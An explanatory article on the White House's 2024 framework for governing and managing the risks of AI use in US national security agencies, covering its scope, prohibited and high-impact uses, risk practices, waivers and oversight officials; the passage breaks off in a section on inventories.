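# The Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security

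## What the Framework was and which AI it covered

The *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (the Framework) was a White House policy on how US defence, intelligence and other security agencies could use artificial intelligence. The Executive Office of the President issued it on 24 October 2024, in the closing months of the Biden administration, together with a longer presidential memorandum known as NSM-25. Its rules were grouped into four "pillars": restrictions on use, minimum risk-management practices for the riskier uses, cataloguing and monitoring, and training and accountability.

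The Framework is no longer in force. President Trump rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance" on 5 June 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), and ordered a new policy for the same systems. NSPM-11 does not mention the Framework by name, but the Framework existed to carry out one section of NSM-25, so "associated guidance" almost certainly includes it.

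### Where its authority came from

The process that led to the Framework began with Executive Order 14110, President Biden's wide-ranging order on AI of 30 October 2023. Section 4.8 gave the National Security Adviser (the President's assistant for national security affairs) and the deputy chief of staff for policy 270 days to oversee the drafting of a national security memorandum on AI and submit it to the President (Federal Register, 2023). The memorandum had to cover AI in national security systems, a legal category explained below, and AI for military and intelligence purposes. It also had to require specific risk-management practices for uses that might affect the rights or safety of "United States persons" (broadly, citizens and permanent residents) and, "in appropriate contexts", other people. The deadline fell in late July 2024, and Biden issued the memorandum about three months later.

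That memorandum, NSM-25, is the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Much of it concerned getting more and better AI into government. Biden set three objectives: to lead the world in developing safe AI, to use powerful AI for national security with appropriate safeguards, and to build international rules for AI. Under the first, agencies were to plan large computing facilities, protect American AI companies from foreign espionage, and make it easier for foreign AI specialists to work in the United States. The Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute was to arrange voluntary safety tests of the most capable commercial models. A classified annex covered more sensitive matters, including adversaries' use of AI.

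Most of NSM-25's restraints were in section 4.2. There the White House ordered the Framework as a separate document, gave it its title, and listed ten things it had to contain, including a Chief AI Officer in each agency, a set of prohibited activities, an annual inventory and a procedure for waivers. This list largely determined the Framework's outline, but much of the content still had to be decided. For instance, NSM-25 called for guidance on activities too risky to permit but didn't name any.

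Biden wanted governance policies that could "keep pace with evolving technology". Because the Framework was separate from the memorandum, officials could revise it without asking the President to sign a new memorandum. The heads of the main security departments had 180 days, until late April 2025, to issue or update guidance for their components in line with the Framework, and they had to review that guidance every year.

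### What counts as a national security system

The Framework applied to AI "when it is being used as a component of" a national security system. A federal information security statute, 44 U.S.C. § 3552(b)(6) (*Definitions*, 2020), defines such a system as any information system that an agency operates, or that a contractor or other organisation operates for it, if the system meets either of two tests.

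One test is based on what the system does. A system qualifies if its function, operation or use involves intelligence activities, code-making and code-breaking related to national security, the command and control of military forces, or equipment that is an integral part of a weapon. It also qualifies if it is critical to directly carrying out a military or intelligence mission. A database in which analysts search intercepted messages would meet this test, as would the software a commander uses to send orders to units in the field, or the guidance computer in a missile.

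Under the other test, a system qualifies, whatever it does, if the agency protects it at all times under procedures for information that an executive order or an Act of Congress allows to be kept classified for reasons of defence or foreign policy.

Congress made an exception for routine administrative and business systems, and named payroll, finance, logistics and personnel management as examples. The exception limits only the clause about systems critical to a mission. A payroll system would therefore still fall within the definition if an agency always kept it under classified procedures, perhaps because it held the names of undercover officers.

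### Why OMB's rules stopped at that line

The rest of the federal government already had rules for its AI when the Framework appeared. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets management rules for federal agencies, had issued them on 28 March 2024 in *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a memorandum known as M-24-10. The memorandum required agencies to follow minimum practices for AI that affected people's rights or safety. Section 2(c) excluded AI in national security systems from the entire memorandum.

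Members of the public had objected to that exclusion when they saw the draft. OMB took comments for about a month at the end of 2023, received more than 200 submissions, and answered them in its *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024). Some commenters thought the statutory definition was too broad. They feared that an agency could shield a system with only a trivial security purpose, particularly in law enforcement and immigration. Others asked how the exclusion would apply to systems that did both security and ordinary work, or that civilian agencies shared with intelligence agencies. A few wanted no exemption for the Department of Defense or the intelligence community, the agencies that gather and analyse intelligence.

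OMB replied that its legal authority did not extend that far. Biden's Executive Order 14110 excluded AI in national security systems from OMB's guidance, in section 10.1(i), and left those systems to the forthcoming national security memorandum. OMB also cited limits set by Congress. The Advancing American AI Act, one of the statutes behind M-24-10, does not apply to the intelligence community, and its requirement to inventory AI uses does not apply to the Department of Defense.

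These reasons do not carry equal weight in every case, because the limits in the Act concern particular bodies. The commenters were worried about cases like a national security system in an immigration agency outside the intelligence community. For such a system, the only specific obstacle OMB named was the executive order, and Biden himself had chosen in that order where to put the rules. In response to concerns about the breadth of the definition, OMB said that agencies could not use the national security label lightly, since federal law limits the grounds for it and it brings strict cybersecurity controls. That is a fair reason to doubt that agencies would reclassify systems just to escape M-24-10, but it does less to address the worry about systems that already qualified. The rules for those systems depended on what the later memorandum would require.

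### Two rulebooks

The Framework states that all federal use of AI was meant to fall under either M-24-10 "and its successor policies" or the Framework itself.

The Department of Defense had systems on both sides of the line. Suppose that it used one AI tool to catch errors in soldiers' pay and another to pick out military vehicles in satellite images. The pay tool came under M-24-10, because the statute names payroll among the routine systems that do not count as critical to military missions. The department had to publish only aggregate figures on such uses, whereas most agencies had to list each one. The image tool involved intelligence activities, so the Framework governed it. Which document applied depended on how the technology was used. If the department had used one commercial language model for routine personnel letters on an ordinary network and for intelligence reports on a classified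 one, M-24-10 would have applied to the first use and the Framework to the second.

When a system fell under the Framework, the requirements applied only to "system functionality that implements or is reliant on AI", a phrase taken from M-24-10. In the satellite example, the department would have had to assess the software that recognised vehicles and any feature that depended on its output, such as an automatic alert. It would not have had to run the same checks on the image archive or the login page. The rules covered both new AI and AI already in use, whether agencies had bought or built it.

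NSM-25 and the Framework named the same officials to carry out the rules: the Secretaries of Defense, State, the Treasury, Homeland Security, Energy and Commerce, the Attorney General, and the Director of National Intelligence, who acted for all 18 parts of the intelligence community. The head of any other agency that used AI as part of a national security system was automatically included.

Six activities fell outside the Framework, under a footnote to its section on scope:

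- regulation, where an agency was making law or policy about other people's AI;
- examination of an AI product because its provider was, or might become, the target of enforcement or of a national security action;
- work on tests and standards meant for the public or for the government as a whole;
- basic and applied research, unless its purpose was to develop a particular AI application for the agency;
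- trials of a vendor's product, or of a freely available one, solely to decide whether to acquire it, so long as the agency was not otherwise using it in its operations;
- use of AI under controlled conditions to carry out the testing that the Framework itself required.

The last two exclusions were needed because an agency had to run a system to check it, so it could not finish its checks beforehand. The research exclusion left the most room for interpretation, because the line between applied research and developing a particular application is often a matter of judgement, and the agency made that judgement first.

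Some AI also fell under neither the Framework nor M-24-10, despite the promise that one or the other would cover everything. The Framework's first four exclusions match those in the scope section of M-24-10 almost word for word, so neither document covered a regulator's work on private companies' AI or a basic research project. The definition of a "covered agency", meaning one that the Framework bound, left a second gap. The law firm Covington noted in its analysis of NSM-25 that the definition left out the Executive Office of the President, the Government Accountability Office (Congress's auditor) and the Federal Election Commission. This probably mattered little for the auditor and the election commission, but the Executive Office includes the staff of the National Security Council. AI in a national security system that the White House ran for itself appears to have fallen under neither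 document, because M-24-10 did not apply to the system and the Framework did not bind the office.

On 3 April 2025, after M-24-10 had been in force for about a year, the Trump administration replaced it with Memorandum M-25-21, the Executive Office of the President's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), which again excluded national security systems. The Framework provided for "successor policies", so the dividing line stayed where it was, with M-25-21 on the civilian side. However, part of the Framework's list of high-impact uses came from an appendix to M-24-10 and did not mention a successor, so after April 2025 that passage referred to a memorandum that OMB had withdrawn.

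### Legal force

The Framework bound agencies as presidential policy. An official who ignored it was disobeying the President's instructions, and any consequences would come from inside the executive branch. People outside government could not enforce it, because a footnote ruled out any "right or benefit, substantive or procedural" against the United States or its employees, a standard clause in such documents. If an agency had skipped every check the Framework required and its AI tool had wrongly marked a traveller as a security threat, the traveller could not have sued over the skipped checks and would have needed a claim under the Constitution or a statute.

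The Framework could still impose broad requirements within the executive branch. For example, it required military uses of AI to adhere to the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States had announced in November 2023. The declaration is not legally binding on the states that endorse it, but the Framework made its principles compulsory for American agencies, at least while the Framework was in effect.

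The National Security Council's Deputies Committee, made up of the second-ranking officials of the departments concerned, had to approve the Framework and review it periodically. Changing the rules required a meeting of the committee but not a vote in Congress.

The Framework had a weaker legal basis than M-24-10, which rested on statutes. As OMB explained in its reply to commenters, the AI in Government Act of 2020 directs it to issue a memorandum to agencies on their use of AI, so a new administration could rewrite that guidance but was legally required to issue some. The Framework's authority came from an executive order and a presidential memorandum, and any later President could withdraw both.

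Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which had led to the Framework, on 20 January 2025, the day he took office, according to a note in *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*. Three days later, in Executive Order 14179, he told his advisers to review all policies, directives, orders and other actions taken under the revoked order (Federal Register, 2025). The review covered NSM-25, which Biden had issued to fulfil section 4.8 of that order. Lawyers at Covington had written after the November 2024 election that they could not tell whether Trump would rescind, replace or keep NSM-25. He did none of these formally for more than sixteen months, and the Framework remained in place until he signed NSPM-11.

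## Prohibited and high-impact uses

The first of the Framework's four pillars sorted AI by what an agency used it to do. It prohibited some uses outright and others unless the agency met certain conditions. High-impact uses, which could create significant risks, were allowed if the agency followed minimum practices such as testing and human oversight. Uses that affected the government's own staff formed a third category, which required further safeguards. For all other uses, the Framework encouraged the minimum practices but did not require them.

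### The nine prohibitions

The Framework began with a general rule against uses of AI that would violate domestic or international law or pose "unacceptable levels of risk", and listed nine specific prohibitions. Six had no stated exceptions. The other three, which covered reading emotions, estimating casualties and circulating reports written by AI, permitted the activity under certain conditions.

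All nine prohibitions applied only when an agency used AI "with the intent or purpose to" do something on the list. Suppose an agency trained a tool to score people as security risks, using old case files in which investigators had concentrated on one ethnic group. The tool might give members of that group higher scores even if no one intended it. The ban on discrimination would not have applied, but the tool would probably have counted as high-impact, and the agency would then have had to look for such disparities and reduce them.

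Three prohibitions protected civil rights. Agencies could not use AI to profile, target or track people "based solely on" their exercise of legally protected rights, such as free expression and assembly. They also could not use it to "unlawfully suppress or burden" free speech or the right to a lawyer, or to "unlawfully disadvantage" someone because of ethnicity, national origin, race, sex, gender, gender identity, sexual orientation, disability or religion.

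Because of the word "unlawfully", the second and third prohibitions covered only conduct that was already illegal. For example, American intelligence officers must submit their memoirs for security review before publication. An agency could have used an AI tool to search the manuscripts for secrets, because that burden on speech would have been lawful. The two prohibitions made clear that officials could not use AI to get around existing law, but they added little to that law.

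The word "solely" drew more criticism. Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center for Justice, a civil-liberties research group, wrote that agencies can typically point to some factor besides speech. Her objection appeared in a collection of expert reactions published by Just Security, a law and policy journal. For example, the Framework forbade an agency to use AI to track the posts and movements of people who had organised a lawful protest if the protest was its only reason. But if the agency could also cite one organiser's old arrest for trespassing, it could argue that tracking that person no longer rested solely on protected activity. Patrick Toomey of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) wrote in the same collection that intelligence work at the Department of Homeland Security and the FBI had long shown how easily officials get around such limits.

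Officials had defended the prohibitions in general terms the evening before publication. On the White House's *Background Press Call on the U.S. Approach* (2024), one official said that the bans were "not surprising" but "clear", and that agencies experiment less with AI when they do not know what the rules allow. This is a good reason to have a list, but it doesn't answer Patel and Toomey, because an agency reading the rule on protected rights could not tell how substantial its additional reason had to be.

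Two more prohibitions concerned what AI may infer about a person. One barred agencies from using AI to detect, measure or infer someone's emotional state "except for a lawful and justified reason". The only example given was supporting the health of government personnel who had consented, but the exception was not limited to health. A team questioning a detainee could have argued that it had a lawful and justified reason to measure his fear with software. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist and former White House official, noted this caveat in Just Security but was still encouraged to see emotion detection on the list.

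The other prohibition barred agencies from inferring a person's religion, ethnicity, race, sexual orientation, disability, gender identity or political identity by "relying solely on biometrics data", such as measurements of a face or fingerprint. An agency could not have used a program that guessed a man's religion from his face alone, but the ban would not have covered one that also used his name and his phone's location history. The second program would probably have been more accurate and more intrusive.

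For the military, the most important conditional prohibition concerned casualty estimation, in which planners estimate before a strike how many civilians it might kill and what else it might damage. The Framework prohibited AI for this purpose, including for detecting whether noncombatants were present, unless the agency tested the system rigorously within well-defined uses and throughout its life, and the trained staff responsible for the estimates oversaw it with "appropriate levels of judgment and care". Both conditions closely match ethical principles for AI that the Department of Defense (DoD) adopted in February 2020 and repeated in its directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), so for DoD the rule mostly turned existing principles into conditions of use. The rule set no maximum error rate, so DoD could decide for itself how accurate an estimate had to be.

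Agencies could not let AI make the final decision on a person's immigration status, including asylum, or on whether the person could enter the country. This ban had no exceptions, but it covered only the final decision. AI could still read the file, score the applicant and recommend a refusal, and the ban did not specify how much of the file the deciding officer had to read.

The framework barred agencies from producing and circulating intelligence analysis "based solely on AI outputs" unless a warning made this clear to readers. With that warning, an agency could circulate a report written entirely by AI. An agency that gave no warning might still have had a defence if an analyst had rewritten only the summary, since the report would no longer have been based solely on AI.

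The last prohibition barred agencies from removing a human "in the loop" for actions critical to "informing and executing" a decision by the President to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Breaking Defense's *How new White House AI memo impacts, and restricts, the Pentagon* (2024) called this one of the few blanket bans in the document and a reaffirmation of long-standing American policy. Because it included "informing", the ban covered more than the launch order. An agency could not, for instance, have let AI alone warn the President of incoming missiles, but it could have used AI to analyse radar data for an officer who then judged whether the warning was real. The text did not specify how much time or independent information that officer needed.

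### High-impact uses

A use was high-impact if the AI's output served as "a principal basis" for a decision or action that could create or worsen significant risks. The risks could be to people's safety, privacy, civil liberties, and human or civil rights, or to national security, democratic values and international norms. Agencies had to check every existing or planned use against this definition. They also had to presume that a use was high-impact if the AI "controls or significantly influences" the outcome of any of seven activities:

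- tracking or identifying people in real time, based solely on biometrics, for military or law enforcement action;
- classifying someone as a known or suspected terrorist, an insider threat or another national security threat, to inform decisions that could affect the person's safety, liberty, job, immigration status, entry to the country or constitutional rights;
- determining someone's immigration classification, or entry or admission to the United States;
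- the activities in Appendix I of M-24-10, OMB's memorandum on civilian AI, if they took place in the United States, affected US persons or had a bearing on immigration or entry;
- designing, developing, testing, managing or decommissioning sensitive chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials and systems that someone might unintentionally make usable as weapons;
- operating malicious software that let AI rewrite code without human oversight in ways that risked unintended behaviour, autonomous spread or physical damage to critical infrastructure;
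- using AI as the sole means of producing and circulating finished intelligence analysis.

The presumption had a lower threshold than the definition. If an officer weighed an AI score alongside an interview and a criminal record, the score might significantly influence the result without being a principal basis for it. The presumption would have covered that score in an asylum decision, but for an activity not on the list, the agency could have concluded that the use was not high-impact. M-24-10 had a similar presumption, and OMB let an agency's Chief AI Officer, the senior official for AI governance, set it aside with adequate justification. The Framework's passage on high-impact uses described no such procedure and did not make clear how an agency could show that a listed use was low-risk.

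The seven activities were examples, and the definition could cover others. A casualty estimate that met both conditions described above would usually have been high-impact too, because commanders rely on such estimates for decisions that put lives at risk.

Several subjects appeared on both lists, and which list applied depended on how much of the decision the agency gave to the AI. For example, a tool in an intelligence system might flag a visa applicant as a suspected terrorist. If the tool also refused the applicant admission without an officer deciding, the agency broke the rule on immigration decisions, regardless of how much it had tested the tool. If the tool only produced a flag for an officer to consider, the agency could use it, but had to presume it was high-impact and complete the minimum practices, because the tool classified a person as a threat to inform a decision about entry.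 A program that only put applications in order of arrival would probably have fallen into neither category.

### Government staff, and additions by departments

The third category covered AI whose output was "a significant basis" for a decision with a legal, material or similarly significant effect on members of the armed forces, federal civilian employees or people with a job offer from the agency. A "significant" basis is a lower standard than the "principal" one for high-impact uses. Agencies had to presume that AI fell into this category if it controlled or significantly influenced any of three kinds of outcome:

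- hiring, including pay and benefits;
- promotion, demotion or dismissal;
- assessments of staff members' job performance, or diagnoses of their physical or mental health.

The definition did not cover applicants whom an AI screening tool rejected at the first stage, because they had no job offer. But the presumption covered making hiring decisions, which includes screening, so an agency that read the rules cautiously would have included such tools.

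Department heads had to add categories to any of the three lists "as needed" for their own missions, but the Framework gave them no power to remove any. They had to publish unclassified lists of the prohibited and high-impact categories they added, and send the lists to the National Security Adviser. They could put sensitive entries in classified annexes, so a published list might be incomplete. If the Department of Energy had prohibited a use of AI in weapons design, for example, it might have kept the prohibition secret because describing it would reveal something about the design.

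### The borrowed appendix

The fourth high-impact activity was by far the broadest because it covered OMB's long list of civilian uses that could affect safety or rights. The safety uses in OMB's Appendix I included controlling electrical grids, moving vehicles autonomously and controlling access to government buildings. The rights uses included predicting crime, monitoring social media for law enforcement, using facial recognition in public places and detecting emotion or deception. Because emotion detection was on the list, an agency that qualified for the exception to the emotion ban would often have had to treat its tool as high-impact.

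The Framework borrowed these activities only where they took place in the United States, affected US persons or had a bearing on immigration. An unarmed surveillance drone that flew itself over Texas would have come under the item. The same drone over a foreign country generally would not have, unless it affected US persons or had a bearing on immigration. If it did neither, the agency would have had to apply the general definition.

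OMB replaced M-24-10 with M-25-21 in April 2025, leaving the status of the borrowed list unclear. The item that refers to the list may have lapsed along with M-24-10, shifted to the corresponding provisions of M-25-21, or continued to refer to the 2024 list as OMB wrote it.

The third reading fits the text best. The Framework mentioned "successor policies" when it divided federal AI between M-24-10 and itself, and again when it referred to the directive on autonomous weapons, but not in this item. The item also used the appendix only to describe activities, which a withdrawn document can still do. However, the Framework did not settle the point. An agency that thought the item had lapsed could have stopped presuming that the drone over Texas was high-impact, although it would still have had to check the drone against the general definition. The uncertainty lasted until NSPM-11, fourteen months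 later.

### Autonomous weapons

The Framework's one sentence on autonomous weapons left them to Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 "and successor or related policies". The version of the directive then in force, from January 2023, defined an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous system engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The department revised the directive in 2026.

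The directive required autonomous weapons to be designed to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also required realistic testing, trained operators and legal review, but it did not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each attack. Many autonomous weapons also needed approval from two under secretaries and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff before formal development and again before fielding.

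Semi-autonomous weapons did not need this senior approval, and neither did certain defensive systems that operators supervised and that fired only at objects, such as a ship's guns shooting down incoming missiles. Weapons that used only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects were also exempt. The Deputy Secretary of Defense could waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

The directive did not apply to autonomous cyber capabilities, so the Framework's item on malicious software partly filled a gap. The directive also bound only the Department of Defense. The Framework's sentence could be read as requiring an intelligence agency outside the department to follow the directive's policies if it wanted an autonomous weapon, but it did not specify who would take the place of the department's three approving officials.

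On the press call, a reporter asked whether the United States would consider a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, and pointed out that the military was already using AI to help choose targets in the Middle East. The White House officials referred her to the Framework, the directive and the political declaration on military AI, which they said around 60 countries had joined. They did not say whether the government would support a ban. As Breaking Defense noted, the new policy mainly covered AI that analyses information and informs decisions, whereas many arms control activists worried most about the weapons themselves.

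### Objections to the lists as a whole

In July 2024, three months before the Framework appeared, the Brennan Center (2024), the ACLU and ten other civil-liberties groups sent the White House a letter with examples of uses they wanted it to ban or "heavily" restrict. The Framework met some of their requests. It prohibits emotion recognition and the tracking of protected activities, with the qualifications described above. Through the borrowed appendix, it also treats predictive policing, risk scoring and social media monitoring as high-impact in many settings.

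The White House did not ban mass surveillance. Real-time biometric tracking was on the high-impact list, but only where it relied solely on biometrics and was used for military or law enforcement action. Neither list mentioned target selection by name, though the groups had also named it. Software that identified a person as a militant would have been high-impact under the item on terrorists and other threats. Software that identified a building as an arms store would have been high-impact only if it met the general definition, which it probably would have if commanders relied on it heavily.

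The lists also classified AI by use, regardless of the type of model. A journalist on the press call cited a paper from the research group AI Now Institute that warned that commercial generative tools make too many errors for national security work and may draw on Americans' personal data. The lists did not exclude such tools. The White House officials replied that agencies must accredit any system before using it, that they would begin with pilots and experiments, and that the Framework would need continuous updating.

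Ashley Deeks, a law professor and former deputy legal adviser to the National Security Council, objected to letting each agency assess its own high-impact operations. In Just Security, she proposed that the council generally lead a joint review of them, similar to the process that reportedly exists for targeted killings and offensive cyber operations. The ACLU also objected, saying in a statement quoted by Newsday (2024) that agencies would be allowed to "police themselves". The closest officials came to answering this concern on the call was to say that a group of government lawyers was working to ensure compliance with existing law and address new legal questions. This check was internal to the executive branch and fell short of the case-by-case review Deeks wanted.

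Other critics worried that the lists might forbid too much. Brandon Pugh of the R Street Institute, a think tank, wrote in Just Security that China and other competitors would not respect American limits. He wanted the government to keep reviewing the categories so that they did not "unduly" limit useful applications. Jake Sullivan (2024), in *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security*, promised regular updates but rejected the idea that safeguards would slow agencies down. He argued that "uncertainty breeds caution" and compared the rules to early railway safety standards, which had let trains run faster. Michael Horowitz, who had recently left a senior Pentagon AI post, told Breaking Defense that the policy balanced clear limits with rapid adoption.

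Sullivan's argument works best for rules that need little interpretation, such as the ban on final immigration decisions by AI. It is weaker for the emotion rule, because officials had to decide what counted as a "justified" reason to use emotion detection. A cautious official might have dropped the idea while a bolder one went ahead.

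## Risk checks, waivers and the officials responsible

An agency that classed a use of AI as high-impact had to follow twelve minimum practices. The Framework gave agencies 180 days, until 22 April 2025, to begin following them for both new and existing systems. Most of the practices resembled those in OMB's memorandum M-24-10. OMB had exempted the intelligence community from that part of the memorandum, so the Framework brought intelligence agencies under rules similar to those civilian agencies already had.

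### The twelve practices applied to one system

Before using a tool like the one described earlier, which flagged visa applicants as possible terrorists for an officer to consider, an agency had to complete a risk and impact assessment covering the tool's purpose, expected benefits and potential risks. The Framework called for evidence, in figures or reasoned argument, that the tool would do the job better than alternatives such as hiring more analysts. The agency also had to consider how the tool might fail, for example by confusing two people with the same name or missing someone whose name officials had spelled differently in two databases. If the benefits did not "meaningfully outweigh" the risks the agency could not reduce, it should not use the tool.

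The assessment also covered the data behind the tool. If the agency could not see the training data, for example because a company had built the tool, it had to get an adequate description from the supplier. It then had to record, as far as practicable, where the data came from, whether the source was reliable, how the data related to the task, whether they covered the range of cases the tool would be used on, and how the agency would measure and limit errors. A tool trained mostly on applicants from three countries, for instance, might do badly on applicants from other countries. Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center, writing in Just Security's *The U.S. National Security Memorandum on AI*, welcomed the data check as an addition to OMB's rules, but OMB's M-24-10 already contained a very similar check with fewer qualifications.

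Next, the agency had to test the tool in a realistic setting. It could have run the tool on old applications whose outcomes it knew, then tried it at one consulate. If the tests did not show that the tool worked as intended, delivered its benefits and kept the risks under control, the agency was not supposed to use it.

As with casualty estimates, the Framework set no maximum error rate, so the agency had to decide what was acceptable. Even a low error rate can produce mostly false flags when a tool looks for something rare. If ten of a million applicants were terrorists, a tool that caught nine of them and wrongly flagged one innocent person in a thousand would produce about 1,009 flags, and more than 99 per cent of them would be wrong.

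Someone not directly involved in developing the tool then had to evaluate it for its planned use, "to the extent practicable", and make the evaluation available to the agency's AI Governance Board. The agency also had to look for causes of unlawful discrimination or harmful bias and reduce them. This included checking whether the tool was much less accurate for some demographic groups. M-24-10 went further and required agencies to stop using AI for decisions if they could not adequately reduce the risk of unlawful discrimination.

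Three practices concerned the people using the tool. The agency had to guard against automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily. It had to train and assess the tool's operators, who needed to know its limits, its likely failures and, in general terms, how it worked. In the example above, an officer who didn't know that nearly all the flags were wrong might have refused hundreds of innocent people. The agency also had to ensure appropriate human oversight, with someone clearly accountable for each decision and a procedure for referring difficult ones to senior officials.

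The remaining five practices continued after the tool was in use. The agency needed:

- a safe way for staff to report unsafe, anomalous or prohibited uses;
- regular monitoring and testing, with the results available to operators;
- periodic reviews by people of whether the tool's setting, risks or benefits had changed;
- action to reduce new risks, "as appropriate";
- senior approval for uses that carried significant risks, or that could harm the country's reputation, its foreign policy or international norms.

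M-24-10 was also stricter about this later stage. It required a human review, with new tests, at least once a year and after any significant change, whereas the Framework asked for reviews at "appropriate intervals". OMB ordered agencies to stop using AI whose risks stayed above an acceptable level. The Framework had only the two stopping rules given above, on weak benefits and failed tests, and worded both with "should". M-24-10 also used "should" in its versions of those rules, but it separately ordered agencies to stop using any AI that did not comply. The Framework required agencies to follow its practices "before using" high-impact AI, but it was much less clear about when they had to switch off a system that had passed its checks and later got worse.

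These practices were a minimum. Agencies had to identify further risks specific to each use, add practices where appropriate, and report the changes to the National Security Adviser.

### Protections for the government's own staff

For AI that affected federal personnel, agencies had to follow the same twelve practices and add four protections, also by 22 April 2025. Suppose an agency used AI to help decide which analysts should keep their access to classified information. It had to:

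- consult the workforce and its representatives about the system, as appropriate;
- tell the people affected that it was using AI and get their consent, as appropriate;
- notify an analyst if AI had informed a decision against him, so far as law and policy allowed;
- give an analyst who disputed the decision timely consideration by a human and a possible remedy, where practicable.

The qualifications gave agencies a lot of discretion, but the visa applicant had no equivalent rights. Patrick Toomey of the ACLU called the lack of notice and redress for individuals "a huge hole", and noted that OMB's rules for civilian AI provided for both. His criticism holds for the public, though not for government staff. Secrecy explains part of the difference, since telling a suspected terrorist that software had flagged him could reveal an investigation. But it does not explain why an agency could not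 tell an applicant afterwards if its suspicion proved false.

### Waivers

An agency could skip one or more of the minimum practices if its Chief AI Officer granted a waiver. Each waiver covered a specific AI application or component and lasted no more than a year, though the officer could renew it. The officer first had to consult the agency's civil liberties and privacy officers "or other relevant agency officials". The officer then had to find in writing, after assessing the risks of that system in its setting, that following the practice would do one of three things:

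- increase risks to privacy, civil liberties or safety;
- create an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations";
- cause exceptionally grave damage to national security.

The privacy ground for a waiver might have applied if the agency had needed to collect every applicant's religion to check the visa tool for religious bias. The operational ground might have applied if the agency had learned of an imminent attack and wanted to use the tool before it finished testing. Waiving the testing practice would also have removed the rule requiring the agency to stop if the tool failed its tests.

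M-24-10 had similar grounds for waivers but did not mention damage to national security. The Framework's addition of that ground probably had a limited effect, because "exceptionally grave damage" is the standard the government uses to define top secret information, and few missed checks would have met it. The operational ground was easier to meet, because the Framework did not define "unacceptable" or "critical". OMB had already used the same words for civilian agencies. When OMB published its draft, the Brennan Center urged it to tighten the waiver standards.

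Chief AI Officers could not delegate the power to grant waivers. They had to keep a central record of waivers, reassess each one if the system's circumstances changed significantly, and decide each year whether to reauthorise it. When they granted or revoked a waiver, they had to tell the agency's leadership immediately and send the department head and the National Security Adviser the scope, reasons and evidence within three days. M-24-10 allowed 30 days for the equivalent report to OMB. But neither the department head nor the National Security Adviser had to approve a waiver, and the civil liberties officer could not block one.

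The Framework required less public disclosure about waivers than M-24-10 did. In M-24-10, OMB told civilian agencies to publish a summary of each waiver and its justification, as far as law and policy allowed. The Framework required the Secretary of Defense, the Director of National Intelligence and other department heads to publish each year only the total number of waivers and how many were active. Those totals would not have shown whether an agency had waived something as minor as a training course or as serious as system testing.

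Waivers applied only to the minimum practices. *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security* (Liang, 2024) points out that agencies could not use them for prohibited uses. This was important for casualty estimation because the prohibition itself included the requirements for rigorous testing and trained oversight. A Chief AI Officer could have waived the ordinary testing practice for a casualty estimation system, but the military would still have had to test the system rigorously before using it.

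The civil-liberties groups that wrote to the White House in July 2024 had asked that any waivers be time-limited and "strictly necessary". The Framework set a time limit but did not cap renewals or require agencies to show that they had no other way to solve the problem.

### The Chief AI Officer and the governance board

Each covered agency without a Chief AI Officer had to appoint one by 23 December 2024. The officer advised the head of the agency on AI, kept the inventory, oversaw compliance, carried out risk assessments where necessary and set up controls to keep the agency from using AI that broke the rules. The officer also had to find promising uses, remove barriers to them and advocate the benefits of AI within the agency and, where appropriate, to the public. The White House had required in NSM-25 that one official in each agency be responsible for both "promoting AI innovation"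 and managing its risks.

Much of the time these duties would not have conflicted. A Chief AI Officer who wanted consular staff to use the visa tool had good reason to test it well, because staff would soon ignore a tool that was usually wrong. The duties would have conflicted when a check threatened to delay or end a project the officer had promoted. An officer who had told the head of the department that the visa tool was ready could then have waived the tests that might have shown otherwise. An officer who had not been directly involved in developing the tool could also have carried out its independent evaluation, and then chaired the board that received the evaluation.

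Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* found that 89 per cent of the Chief AI Officers whom federal agencies had publicly named already had other principal duties, often as chief information officer or chief data officer. The figure covers the whole government, so the share in security agencies may have differed. An official who had bought a system as chief information officer might have had to judge, as Chief AI Officer, whether it was safe to use.

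M-24-10 and the later M-25-21 also made Chief AI Officers responsible for both promoting AI adoption and overseeing compliance. There is a practical case for combining the roles, because an official who only enforced rules might hear about a project too late to change it. But the Framework weakened a safeguard in M-24-10. That memo required the deputy secretary of each large civilian department to chair its AI Governance Board, with the Chief AI Officer as vice-chair, and required the full board to meet at least twice a year. Under the Framework, the Chief AI Officer chaired the board or chose someone else to do so, and the board met as often as it needed to.

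Agencies had to set up these boards by 23 December 2024 too, though they could rely on existing ones. Each board needed senior officials responsible for information technology, cybersecurity, data, privacy and civil liberties, acquisition, budget and legal matters, and someone from the part of the agency that would use the AI. OMB's list for civilian boards also included civil rights, equity and statistics. A department that relied on its existing civilian board could have kept the wider membership and, if its Chief AI Officer agreed, the deputy secretary as chair.

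The main check on the Chief AI Officer was a separate group of oversight officials. Each agency's head had to designate them to oversee privacy, civil liberties, transparency and safety in the agency's use of AI, and they reported directly to the head or principal deputy. Many agencies already had privacy and civil liberties officers under a 2007 statute. The Framework told department heads to give these officials enough information, expertise, training and funding. It said only that agencies "should" consider giving them tasks such as investigating misuse, handling complaints and consulting outside groups.

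### Inventories, data and reports of misuse

Every year, each agency had to send the National Security Adviser an inventory of its high-impact uses, including those under waivers. Each entry described the use, its purpose and benefits, its risks and how the agency was managing them. For the Department of Defense, this was more demanding than reporting totals, as it had to do for its civilian AI. But if an agency wrongly decided that a system was not high-impact, it would have left the system out of the inventory, and the White House might never have learned of it.

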